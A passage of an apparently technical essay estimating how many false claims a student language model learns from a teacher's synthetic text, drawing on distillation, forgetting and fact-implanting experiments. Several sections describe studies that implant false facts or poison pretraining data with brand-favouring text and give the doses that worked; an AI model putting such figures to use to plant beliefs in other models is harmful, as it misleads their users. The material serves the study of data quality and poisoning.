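In the UHU example, the student has 800 exposures to an answer, true or false. The interpolated curve for the 360-million-parameter model gives it about a 91% chance of learning one. Multiplying by the 30% false share gives a 27% chance that it names the Netherlands, compared with 75% if there were no competing true statements. If the student always gives its most probable answer, it will usually say Germany, so the chance that it names the Netherlands is below 27%.

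No experiment has confirmed this first guess for a full-sized student. It treats all exposures as equal, whether they come early or late and whether the text is a chatty comment or an encyclopedia entry. It also treats wrong answers as unrelated to one another. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, the wrong answer varied between problems but depended on a digit visible to the model. The correct share was about 43–45%, compared with 55–57% for random errors. This result is hard to interpret, because the correct solution still did better than the particular false one in the data, and the lower share may only reflect lower confidence. But it raises the possibility that a student could learn a teacher's habit, such as giving everyone with a Russian-sounding surname a Russian birthplace, even when no single person's birthplace comes up often.

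### Overriding what the student already knows

The estimate is least accurate when the false statements come after the student has learned the truth. A model such as Qwen2.5 had presumably been trained on many statements that the cheetah is the fastest land animal before Churina and colleagues began their training. About 90 false texts per question were enough to reverse most of its preferences. Counting all the true statements from pretraining would have given a tiny false share and a very wrong prediction.

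Larger models can need far more documents to learn a false fact. In *Believe It or Not*, researchers implanted false facts in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, by finetuning it (training the finished model further) on synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. They tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model typically began to adopt a false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. Still more documents helped when the fact was implausible.

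Each document contained part of a detailed story in which the false fact was true. A single document could include the claim several times, so there could be more repetitions of the claim than documents.

It isn't clear why this took so many more exposures than the Qwen experiments did. The student was much larger, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which can slow learning. The web pages may have diluted the effect. The tests were also harder, since they included open-ended questions as well as a choice between a true and a false option.

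Plausibility made a large difference. The researchers sorted their 24 false facts into four groups, ranging from events after the model's training data ended to violations of basic science. The claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour contradicts only some news coverage, while the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law contradicts physics that appears in many forms in the training data. By 10,000 documents, the model usually accepted the more plausible claims on direct questions, but its acceptance of the least plausible ones was still growing.

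Repeating a smaller set of documents also worked well for plausible claims, as long as the total amount of training stayed the same, but it worked less well for implausible ones. With 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, the model's acceptance of one implausible claim on open questions fell from 80% to 50%. An unlikely error may therefore do more harm when the teacher restates it in many different documents than when the student trains repeatedly on a few.

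A developer can measure plausibility before training by giving the student a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it assigns to the false option. On most tests, this probability explained around 60% of the variation in how well the implanting worked across the 24 facts. The model's ratings of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success much less well.

A teacher's errors are probably at the easier end of this scale. A teacher usually writes a false statement because it gave that statement a fairly high probability, and a student trained on similar text may already do the same. For example, the false claim "UHU is a Dutch company" doesn't conflict with anything else a model is likely to have learned about glue.

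The apparent authority of the source mattered little. Llama adopted the false facts about equally well whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Removing technical language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Pham and colleagues mention earlier work with somewhat different results, in which models trained on conflicting texts favored the more formal and better-spelled version. If that holds more widely, polished synthetic text could have an advantage over a correct but carelessly written forum post.

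### Small doses in ordinary pretraining

Synthetic errors usually reach a student during pretraining, scattered among billions of tokens about other things. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this with opinions about brands. They added short exchanges that favored one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault, to web text and trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the mixture. The exchanges made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

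They then gave each model 20 new pairs of sentences, identical except for swapped company names, and measured how often it preferred the version that favored the promoted company. Without the added text, models chose that version slightly more than half the time.

The paper gives enough detail to convert percentages of tokens roughly into exposure counts. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on around 52 billion tokens. If 0.001% of those were added text, that is 520,000 tokens. Each exchange was about 37.5 words long, or roughly 50 tokens, which gives about 10,000 exposures to the same general preference. The shifts in this table are percentage points above a model of the same size trained without the added text.

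| Student (parameters) | Share of tokens | Approximate exposures | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 500 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 5,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 50,000 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 6,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 10,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 100,000 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
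| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The number of exposures seems to predict the shift better than the share of tokens. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% had similar numbers of exposures and similar shifts, even though the share differed tenfold. This agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for trigger phrases. But the models also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of exposures.

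The shift leveled off at around 20 points. Increasing the largest model's exposures from 100,000 to a million added almost nothing, and the model still preferred the promoted company in only about 72% of the test pairs.

These figures are a loose guide to factual errors, because "Citroën is more comfortable than Renault" is an opinion. Graf and colleagues drew the exchanges from 40 different texts for each pair of companies, so any single reason for the preference appeared in far fewer exchanges than the total. They also didn't count the statements about the companies in the ordinary web text, so the false share, or its equivalent for opinions, is unknown.

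Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, removed much of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest only 14%. The tuning data contained none of the added exchanges and probably few corrections, since it consisted of general chat and safety examples. The models may have kept what they had learned but become less likely to express the preference in a chat format. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests only the pretrained student could overestimate how much of the effect users will see.

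Graf and colleagues also measured how often a claim survives rewriting. They inserted brand claims into 300 web documents as comments and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the documents, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia. The claim survived in 65.3% of them. At that rate, ten rewrites of a page with a false claim would add about 6.5 exposures instead of ten. A claim central to a page would probably survive more often than an unrelated comment, since there is less reason to leave it out.

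### Direct questions and later decisions

How many exposures a student needs depends heavily on how we test it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained copies of the models on matching true statements.

A direct test used the beginnings of five sentences about each capital and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the true and false endings. After training on the false claims, the models assigned the false capital a higher probability in 95.8–100% of cases. By this standard, they had learned almost every false claim after 1,000 exposures.

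The researchers then had the models use the same facts in a game. The board has eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for models with false training than for those with true training. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 2.7%, although the model preferred the false capital 99.6% of the time on the direct test.

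The rules of the game explain part of this gap because they correct any single wrong answer. The false capital can beat the true one only if the model gets at least two or three of the four questions that separate them wrong. But the gap also appears in the individual answers, before the rules combine them. On one separating question, the smallest Qwen model chose the side with the false capital 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% after true training. On the direct test, it preferred the false capital 100% of the time.

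Counting only the planted answer also misses some of the damage. Overall accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Gemma-2-9B picked the false capital about 10 points more often but lost 26 points of accuracy, so in many of its new mistakes it picked other cities. If some answers are based on Paris and others on Berlin, the rule can choose Rome.

A student can be close to adopting a false claim and still pass a direct test. With 500 false statements per country, two of the Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. For the smaller of the two, the true capital's advantage in those cases had shrunk from a factor of about 100 million per token to about 1.2. Of the 63 games in which this model switched from the true capital to the false one, 26 involved facts that had passed the direct test.

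Some parts of a false claim also last longer than others. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages of real misinformation from Facebook about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts falsely said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various offenses and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. When the researchers asked the model for summaries and briefings about the fires, 15 of 36 answers mentioned arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a test that looked for the number would have missed the other eight false accounts.

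Training a model on true statements after false ones can restore its direct answers without repairing everything that depended on them. Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true capitals in a Qwen model's training text with false ones, then trained the model on the correct facts. It again preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but it won only 10.8% of its games, slightly worse than chance. A model trained only on true statements won 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared beside true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected model won 82.7%. Mixing true and false statements is closer to what most training corpora do, though both results come from a few runs with one model.

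Further training on unrelated text that left out the affected countries did not correct the errors. The Qwen model gave the false capital in 146 of 165 answers afterward, up from 121. This second round was short compared with the billions of tokens in the forgetting experiments, so it doesn't show that the errors would last through a long pretraining run. But a developer who finds a repeated false claim late in training can't rely on the remaining data to remove it unless some of that data states the correct answer.

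## Why consistent errors on niche topics outweigh the overall error rate

To estimate how many false claims a student learns, we add up the chance of learning each one, over every question in the corpus and every wrong answer to it:

L = Σ P(E, C, M)

In this section, a student has learned a false claim if it gives the claim a higher probability than the true answer. L is the expected number of false claims the student learns, and P is the chance that it learns a particular one. P rises with the claim's exposure count (E = n × s × k) and usually with the student's size (M), and it falls with the number of true statements on the same question in all the training data (C).

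Adding up E instead of P gives the total number of false exposures, which is proportional to the teacher's error rate. If P were also proportional to E, the error rate would be enough to predict how many false claims the student learns, however the errors were distributed. But if a student rarely learns a claim from a few exposures and almost always learns it from several hundred, the same number of false statements could teach it no false claims or tens of thousands, depending on how those statements are distributed across claims.

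The examples below assume that the student learns a false claim if E is at least 300 and greater than C. The steepest gains in the experiment by Gaber and colleagues ended at about 300 exposures. This rule gives an upper limit for claims above the threshold, because their model learned only about 94% of the facts even after 1,000 exposures. All the other inputs are illustrative.

### Two teachers with the same error rate

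Suppose a corpus answers one million questions 1,000 times each, for a total of one billion statements. Teacher A answers every question wrong 5% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice. Teacher B always answers 950,000 questions correctly and repeats a single wrong answer to each of the other 50,000.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 5% |
| False statements | 50 million | 50 million |
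| Different false claims | 50 million | 50,000 |
| Exposures per false claim | 1 | 1,000 |
| True statements on the same question | 950 | 0 |
| False claims learned | 0 | up to 50,000 |

The zero for Teacher A depends on how the student chooses its answers. Suppose the student exactly matches the frequencies in its training data. After training on Teacher A's corpus, it gives the true answer to each question a probability of 95% and each of the 50 wrong answers 0.1%. If it samples at a temperature of 1, it is wrong 5% of the time, the same error rate as Teacher B's student averaged over all the questions.

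At a temperature of 0.5, Teacher A's student is wrong only about once in 18,000 answers, while Teacher B's student still gets the same 50,000 questions wrong every time. Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer would correct nearly all of the errors from Teacher A and none of those from Teacher B.

Real students may do better than frequency matching when errors are scattered. In one test by Krestnikov, each mathematics problem came with one correct solution and four different wrong ones. Matching the frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the probability, but an 86-million-parameter model gave it about 36%. This effect is probably weaker for isolated facts than for mathematics, but the example doesn't depend on it, since Teacher A's true answers already outnumber each wrong one by 950 to 1.

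Similar overall scores can also hide different patterns of error in real tests. Ganesh and colleagues found accuracies of roughly 25–30% on both TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, but errors were mostly stable on TruthfulQA and more often unstable on Med-HALT. If a teacher had the same weaknesses when writing a corpus, the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests would be more likely to reach a high exposure count than the medical mistakes.

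*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, studied how strong models learn from weaker ones. It compared random noise with errors that a student could easily imitate, and concluded that the structure of a teacher's mistakes matters as well as how many it makes.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for linear students, a much simpler kind of model. In the simplest case, the student filters out any part of the teacher's error that it can't represent and inherits the rest:

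teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A

A is the error the student would have even after training on perfect answers. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the largest errors follow patterns that the student can represent. Language models are not linear, so these numbers don't carry over to them, but the proof shows that knowing a teacher's exact accuracy may not be enough to determine how much its errors harm the student.

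### Common, middling and rare questions

Real teachers make both scattered and repeated errors, and some questions come up far more often than others. A more realistic corpus of one billion statements might have three bands of questions:

| Band | Questions | Answers per question | Errors | False statements | Exposures per false claim | False claims learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10 questions always wrong | 0.5 million | 50,000 | 0 to 10 |
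| Middle | 400,000 | 1,000 | 5% of questions always wrong | 20 million | 1,000 | up to 20,000 |
| Rare | 10 million | 10 | 30% of answers wrong | 30 million | 10 at most | 0 |

The corpus has 50.5 million false statements, an error rate of about 5%. The audit figures in *Continually self-improving AI* imply a somewhat lower rate, 0.8% to 3.5%, but the comparison between bands matters more here than the overall rate.

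The rare band contains about 59% of the false statements but teaches no false claims under the 300-exposure rule, because even if the teacher gives the same wrong answer to a rare question every time, that answer appears only ten times. The middle band contains 40% of the false statements and could teach 20,000 false claims.

The ten errors in the common band have by far the highest exposure counts, but they concern subjects that people write about often. If human-written text adds 500,000 true statements on each of these questions, the false share is only about 9%, and the student will probably learn the true answer.

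Improving the teacher can therefore lower the error rate a lot without reducing the number of false claims the student learns. If a better teacher made no errors in the rare band, the overall error rate would fall from about 5% to 2%, but the student could still learn 20,000 false claims. If the developer instead corrected half of the repeated errors in the middle band, the error rate would fall only to about 4%, but the number of false claims learned would halve. A larger teacher may mostly reduce the less harmful errors, since Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

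### Little human text, many synthetic passages

The middle band does the most damage because it contains subjects that the teacher often gets wrong and the corpus covers heavily. This combination is less likely in human-written text, where a model is ignorant of a subject because few texts cover it, which also limits how often an error about it can appear.

A teacher model's knowledge of a subject depends heavily on how well its training data covers it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in training data with how well a model recalled them at six points during training. In every language, the model was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly, and this relationship grew stronger as training went on. When human writing on a subject is sparse, the teacher makes more errors about it, and a student trained on much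 the same text has few true statements to correct them.

Synthetic data removes the limit on repetition, because the developer decides how many passages the teacher writes. For example, a teacher might give Russia as the birthplace of Petkov, an obscure Bulgarian chemist, because of his surname. Suppose human-written text gives his true birthplace 20 times, and the teacher names Russia in 400 synthetic passages. If the model trains on each passage once, 400 of the 420 statements about his birthplace are false, or about 95%. For a famous chemist whose birthplace appears 20,000 times in human-written text, the teacher would probably give the right answer. Even if it didn't, 400 false statements would be only about 2% of the total.

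A niche topic is dangerous when it is rare enough in human text that the teacher gets it wrong and nothing contradicts the error, but common enough in the prompts that the error is repeated hundreds of times. This holds even if common facts are easier to overwrite at equal proportions of false text, as Churina and colleagues reported, because in a real corpus the proportion is much higher for these niche topics.

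SYNTH shows how a pipeline can repeat obscure material, because every segment got 100 questions, however well known its subject. According to *It's All Training*, the developers used every section of the 10,000 most important articles but only the opening summary of about 40,000 others. Famous subjects therefore got more questions in total, but an obscure article's summary got as many as any one section of a famous one. The developers also added 8,698 specialized articles on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps found in testing.

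The comparison models in the same paper trained on roughly 150 billion tokens, so a SYNTH model with the same budget would train on its 80 billion tokens about twice. A false claim repeated in the answers to all 100 questions about a segment would then appear about 200 times during training. Most claims will appear less often, and grounding the answers in Wikipedia should keep false claims uncommon. If a developer used the same even coverage but generated the answers without source text, false claims would be repeated a similar number of times and would probably be more common.

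### What changes the answer most

The next table shows what happens to the three-band corpus under different assumptions. It leaves out the ten common errors and assumes the worst case for the rare band, in which the teacher gets 3 million questions wrong the same way every time. In the rows with rewrites, ten new versions replace each passage, all keeping its claim. Only the last row includes other text that supplies true answers.

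| Change | Exposures, middle band | Exposures, rare band | Learned at a threshold of 100 | Learned at 300 | Learned at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one pass, no rewrites) | 1,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Training on a fifth of the corpus | 200 | 2 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Four passes | 4,000 | 40 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Ten rewrites | 10,000 | 100 | 3.02 million | 20,000 | 20,000 |
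| Ten rewrites and four passes | 40,000 | 400 | 3.02 million | 3.02 million | 20,000 |
| Other text adds 2,000 true statements per middle question and 20 per rare one | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of learned claims rises most, by a factor of 151, when enough rewrites and passes raise the rare band's exposures above the threshold, even though the error rate hasn't changed. Small changes in the inputs can determine whether this happens. If only 65% of rewrites keep the false claim, about the survival rate Graf and colleagues measured for inserted brand claims, ten rewrites and four passes give 260 exposures instead of 400. At a threshold of 300, the model then no longer learns the 3 million rare claims.

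Competing text does the most to reduce the damage. Once human-written text contains more than 1,000 true statements on a middle-band question, the student should be more likely to give the true answer than the false one. But with 2,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones, a frequency-matching student that samples at a temperature of 1 would still give the false answer a third of the time.

Rewriting weakens this protection if the teacher writes ten versions of only the pages with the false claim, because the false share goes up. If the teacher also writes ten versions of each correct page, the false share stays about the same and the protection remains.

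Changing only the threshold from 100 to 1,000 makes no difference in the first row, but only because no band lies between those values. In a real corpus, questions occur at every frequency. Suppose the number of questions with at least x answers is 100 million divided by x. If each question has between 10 and 50,000 answers, the corpus contains roughly one billion statements. If the teacher is always wrong on 5% of questions and nothing contradicts its errors, the student learns about 5,000 false claims at a threshold of 1,000, 17,000 at 300 and 50,000 at 100.

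The number of learned claims is now inversely proportional to the threshold. Doubling the number of passes has the same effect as halving the threshold, because both let the model learn claims that occur half as often. Either change adds even more claims if the teacher makes more errors on rarer questions. If the teacher is always wrong on 15% of questions with 100 to 1,000 answers, lowering the threshold from 1,000 to 100 raises the number of learned claims from 5,000 to 140,000.

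These calculations assume that whether a student learns a claim depends on the number of exposures. If it depends instead on the claim's frequency in the training mix, as in the experiments by Gu and colleagues, extra passes over the whole mix don't affect whether the student learns it.

The same experiments show how sharp a frequency threshold can be. When the researchers kept 56.25% of the biographies and repeated them more often to fill the same share of the mix, a 410-million-parameter model learned 39.8% of the original collection. When they kept 62.5%, each biography appeared only 10% less often, but the model learned almost none. An estimate of how many false claims a model learns could therefore be far too low if it puts many of them just below the threshold.

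Student size matters more in this case. The rare claims in the three-band example are 100 times less frequent than the middle ones. Given the exponent of 1.152 that Gu and colleagues measured, a student would need to be about 55 times larger to learn them. If a student with 1 billion parameters could only just learn the middle-band claims, one with 55 billion could learn the rare ones too. This estimate extrapolates a trend from artificial biographies, but it suggests that a corpus that seems safe when tested on a small student could teach a large one many more false claims.

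### Whether ten exposures can teach a claim

The case for focusing on repeated errors holds only if the student almost never learns claims with very few exposures. If the teacher gives a consistent wrong answer to each of 3 million rare questions, the student has to learn only one in 150 of those claims to match the 20,000 from the middle band.

Some evidence suggests the model could learn more than that. Extending the curve from Gaber and colleagues down to ten exposures gives about a 33% chance of learning a claim, or nearly a million false claims from the rare band. Gottesman and colleagues measured 8% for facts in one to ten passages, which would mean 240,000 false claims. Their model also forgot roughly 5% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times, so even high exposure doesn't guarantee learning.

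Both estimates for the rare band are rough and probably too high for a long training run, where forgetting matters more. At 25 tokens per statement, the three-band corpus has 25 billion tokens. If a student trains only on this corpus, ten exposures to a claim are about 2.5 billion tokens apart, close enough for the gains to build up. If the same corpus is spread through a run of 20 trillion tokens, the ten exposures are 2 trillion tokens apart, far beyond the limit of 90 billion to 300 billion that Chang and colleagues estimated for a 7-billion-parameter model. The 1,000 exposures to a middle-band claim would be 20 billion tokens apart, well within that limit.

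Repeated errors are likely to account for most of the false claims a model learns in a long training run, but rare errors could account for most of them in a short run or when the developer puts the synthetic text at the end of training. Even then, the overall error rate would be a poor guide, because it is the same whether ten errors repeat one false claim or make ten different ones, though the model sees the repeated claim ten times as often.

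### Harm from scattered errors

Scattered errors might do damage even if the student never learns any of the individual claims. They could teach it to guess or weaken its knowledge of true facts.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews finetuning experiments that make the first possibility plausible. In those experiments, models hallucinated more as the share of unfamiliar facts in their finetuning data rose. When they couldn't answer a question, they imitated the answers given for unfamiliar examples in that data. A student trained on thousands of confident but unrelated birthdays could likewise learn to answer birthday questions with a date, even when it hasn't learned the right one.

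But true statements can teach the same habit, since the argument by Kalai and colleagues applies even to error-free training text. If every birthday in the corpus were corrected, the student would still be trained on a long list of confident answers. Examples of declining to answer might help more. About 20% of SYNTH's questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. Its developers included them so that the model wouldn't learn to answer everything.

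Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested whether teaching a model new facts can make it less accurate on old ones. They finetuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't. They also tested it on other facts it could recall beforehand, which were not in the finetuning data. Accuracy on those facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they finetuned without the new facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

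To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about things with either ordinary-looking names or random codes for names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, while even a million facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting. If the model had learned to guess or had run out of room, both kinds of facts should have done similar damage. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with facts about similar things.

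A teacher's errors usually concern real people and places, so they could interfere with true knowledge in the same way. The damage in this experiment appeared as the model learned the new facts, so errors that occur once and leave no lasting trace should do much less damage than errors the student learns. If so, repeated errors do additional harm, because each false claim the student learns could also damage its knowledge of similar subjects. This evidence comes from finetuning on new facts that were not deliberately false. The effect could be smaller in pretraining, which would keep repeating many of the older facts.

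Some evidence also suggests that models can absorb random errors with little harm. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied small models that memorized wrong answers in reasoning tasks such as four-digit addition. The models kept using the general method they had learned and stored the exceptions by slightly shifting the activity of existing neurons. But a model has no general method for working out a chemist's birthplace, so scattered errors about isolated facts could do more damage.

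Scattered text can also take up a model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk, which in one version consisted of biographies of 100 million random people. With seven parts junk to one part useful text and 100 exposures to each useful biography, the amount of useful knowledge the model stored fell 20-fold. But the junk made up seven eighths of the data, while the false statements in these examples make up 5%. The junk was also harmful because it was so varied, not because it was false. Millions of obscure but true facts, each stated once, could crowd out useful knowledge in the same way.

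## What students have been observed to inherit from their teachers

If the estimate is right, a student should learn many of its teacher's consistent errors and few of its scattered ones. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by training students on the output of teachers whose mistakes they could measure.

### Translation models trained on a teacher's output

The best evidence about natural errors comes from machine translation. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a large teacher on 12 to 48 million sentences with human translations. The teacher then translated the same sentences. They trained a smaller student on the teacher's translations and a baseline of the student's size on the human translations. The student and the baseline differed only in the translations they trained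 on, so comparing them shows the effect of the teacher's text.

Across five language pairs, the students translated better than the baselines but also memorized more. The researchers counted a translation as memorized if the model produced all of it after seeing at most three quarters of the source sentence. Among the human translations that a model could reproduce exactly, the share it had memorized was 57% higher for students than for baselines. Yet the students had seen only about 18% of the human translations, the ones that the teacher had reproduced word for word.

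The students also memorized some of the teacher's output. One source text ended with the website name "AmarillasLatinas.net", and the student added that name to its German translation even after the researchers cut it from the source. The name looks like boilerplate from a business directory, so the corpus may well repeat it many times.

Students also hallucinated more. They gave the same translation to at least five different source sentences about 14% more often than baselines did. The teachers did this even more often, so the students may have copied it from them. Students also repeated a phrase in a loop 31% more often on average, though the increase varied a lot between language pairs. Copying can't fully explain these loops, because the teachers produced fewer of them than either of the smaller models.

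But the teacher's text also cleaned up some bad data. In one human-written example, a French sentence about a cheese called Pikauba was paired with a German line about cheese made from donkey's milk. On source sentences from low-quality pairs like this, the students' translations scored higher on an automatic quality measure than those of the baselines or even the teachers.

The most relevant result for repeated and scattered errors is that students reproduced very few of the translations to which the teacher had given the lowest probabilities. The teacher would probably translate such a sentence differently a second time, so its mistakes there are scattered. This fits the estimate, but the reason may be that low-confidence translations are harder for a small model to memorize. Dankers and Raunak didn't vary how often an error occurred, so their results can't provide a learning curve.

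The researchers finetuned the teacher for only 200 steps on sentences that it already translated confidently and almost exactly as the humans had. Its new students got stuck in loops 59% less often, but their average translation quality hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at average quality would have missed the improvement.

For linear students, Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, prove that consistent and random errors have different effects. If we test the student on the same inputs it trained on and ignore noise in the correct answers, their result becomes:

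student's expected error = teacher's consistent error + (p / n) × teacher's random error

Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of training examples, and the errors are average squared errors. With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, the student inherits 1% of the random error and all of the consistent error. Averaging several teacher answers to each question reduces only the random error. A language model has far more parameters and can memorize individual examples, so random errors may not average out as well.

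### Forward and reverse KL

The translation students trained on finished text from the teacher. In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. Developers use it mainly after pretraining. The training objective measures the gap between the two models' probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

forward KL = Σ T × log(T / S)

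reverse KL = Σ S × log(S / T)

T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a possible next token, and each sum covers all possible tokens. Forward KL is large when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher often writes. Reverse KL is large when the student often writes something that the teacher wouldn't. If the teacher makes an error that the student almost never makes, forward KL pushes the student strongly toward that error, while reverse KL does so only weakly.

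Ordinary training on teacher-written text is equivalent to minimizing forward KL, because the student's average prediction error equals the forward KL plus a quantity that depends only on the teacher. The student learns to predict the whole corpus, including the teacher's errors, which appear as often as the teacher writes them. The results for forward KL are therefore the relevant ones for a synthetic pretraining corpus.

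### Students of teachers with one planted error

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teachers to make a single error at a known rate. The task was to list scores for eight products or reviews, and the teachers ended the list after the seventh item in about a fifth of their answers. Before distillation, the students made this error at most once in 808 answers.

After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points across four model families. Reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points. For the main pair of Qwen3 models, the researchers also varied the teacher's error rate:

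| Teacher's error rate | Training steps | Student's error rate, forward KL | Student's error rate, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25% | 84 | 1.5% | 0% |
| 8.0% | 84 | 7.1% | 0% |
| 19.4% | 42 | 13.4% | under 0.05% |
| 48.3% | 42 | 25.2% | 0% |
| 77.9% | 42 | 62.8% | 0% |

With forward KL, the student picked up even the rarest error. Each step used 128 lists, so at a rate of 2.25% the error appeared only about 240 times in 84 steps of training.

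The researchers also finetuned students directly on lists written by the teachers, the setup closest to training on a synthetic corpus. The students' error rates rose by 19 to 23 points, while the teachers' own rates were 19% to 22%. The Qwen3 student trained on about 9,000 lists, about 1,750 of which contained the error. Its error rate after training was almost the same as the share of faulty lists, as we would expect if the student simply matched how often the error appeared in its training data.

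Frequency matching also explains why the error was easy to miss. When sampled at a temperature of 1, the Qwen3 students made the error at about the teacher's rate. When they always chose their most probable token, nearly all of their lists were complete, because an error in a fifth of the training lists rarely becomes the most probable answer.

Reverse KL mostly delayed the error. In runs five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students came to make it about as often as the teacher, while the other five almost never made it. Reverse KL also passed on errors that the students already made occasionally. A Qwen3 student that started with the error in 0.11% of its answers was making it at least half as often as the teacher within 42 steps.

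This exception could matter for false facts, because a student trained on much the same web text as its teacher may already give some probability to the same wrong birthplace, and reverse KL could strengthen the error. The teacher's scores can also favor wrong answers more generally. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, compared right and wrong answers that a small Qwen3 model had written to the same questions. On one hard knowledge test, a 32-billion-parameter teacher's scores favored the wrong answer on 66% of the questions. Length may explain part of this, because the score adds up differences over every token.

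### Why a planted error is only partly like a false fact

Ending a list early is a single decision that comes up in every answer, so all 240 examples of the error teach the same habit, which the student can apply to lists it has never seen. A false birthplace applies to only one person, and the student has to connect it to a name that may not come up again for billions of tokens.

Li and colleagues also tested an error in content. They trained a teacher to change "LIMIT 1" to "LIMIT 2" in some database queries, which makes a query return two results instead of one. The teacher did this in 12.9% of the relevant queries. When every training prompt called for such a query, a student trained with forward KL reached 13.5% in 42 steps. With ordinary prompts, of which only one in eight called for such a query, the student needed about 84 steps to reach 12.8%. The slower learning shows that the rate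 of exposure matters, though the wrong number is still a habit that applies to many questions.

The test closest to a false fact used an invented ten-token product ID, which the teacher wrote in 18.5% of its lists. After training with forward KL, the student replaced a real ID with an invented one in 12.3% of its lists, but it never wrote the teacher's invented ID.

The training method probably explains this. The student wrote its own lists, so it could practice the later tokens of the false ID only after it had written the first wrong token. A student that trains on teacher-written text sees the whole ID every time, and could learn the exact false claim more easily than this experiment suggests.

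### Whether students learn facts as well as skills

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated facts from skills by using random tables as facts. Each table gave an output digit for every pair of input digits, with no rule behind it, so the model had to memorize each entry. The skill was combining several lookups in the right order.

Students trained with reverse KL learned the skill well, solving 79% of problems whose structure they had never seen, but they answered only 13% of questions about new tables correctly. Switching to forward KL raised accuracy on new tables from 11% to 54% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 33% to 94% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Whether the student or the teacher had written the text made almost no difference, so the gain came from the direction of the KL divergence.

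The test probably understates how many facts reverse KL passed on, because each answer required four correct lookups. If the lookups succeed or fail independently, the Qwen3 student's 11% accuracy with reverse KL means it got about 58% of single lookups right, and 54% accuracy with forward KL means about 86%. Forward KL still has a substantial advantage.

Tang and Yang also tested real facts by finetuning a teacher on 809 questions about events and other information from 2026. The teacher then answered 85% of them correctly. After distillation with reverse KL, the student answered 10% correctly, compared with 11% before. The same method raised another student's score on competition mathematics from 17% to 24%.

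None of these facts were deliberately false, but the table entries were arbitrary and the students had no way to check them, so they would presumably have learned a wrong entry just as readily. The forward KL results suggest that, with a synthetic corpus, facts pass from teacher to student quite well when the examples are frequent and nothing contradicts them.

### How accurate models trained on synthetic text are

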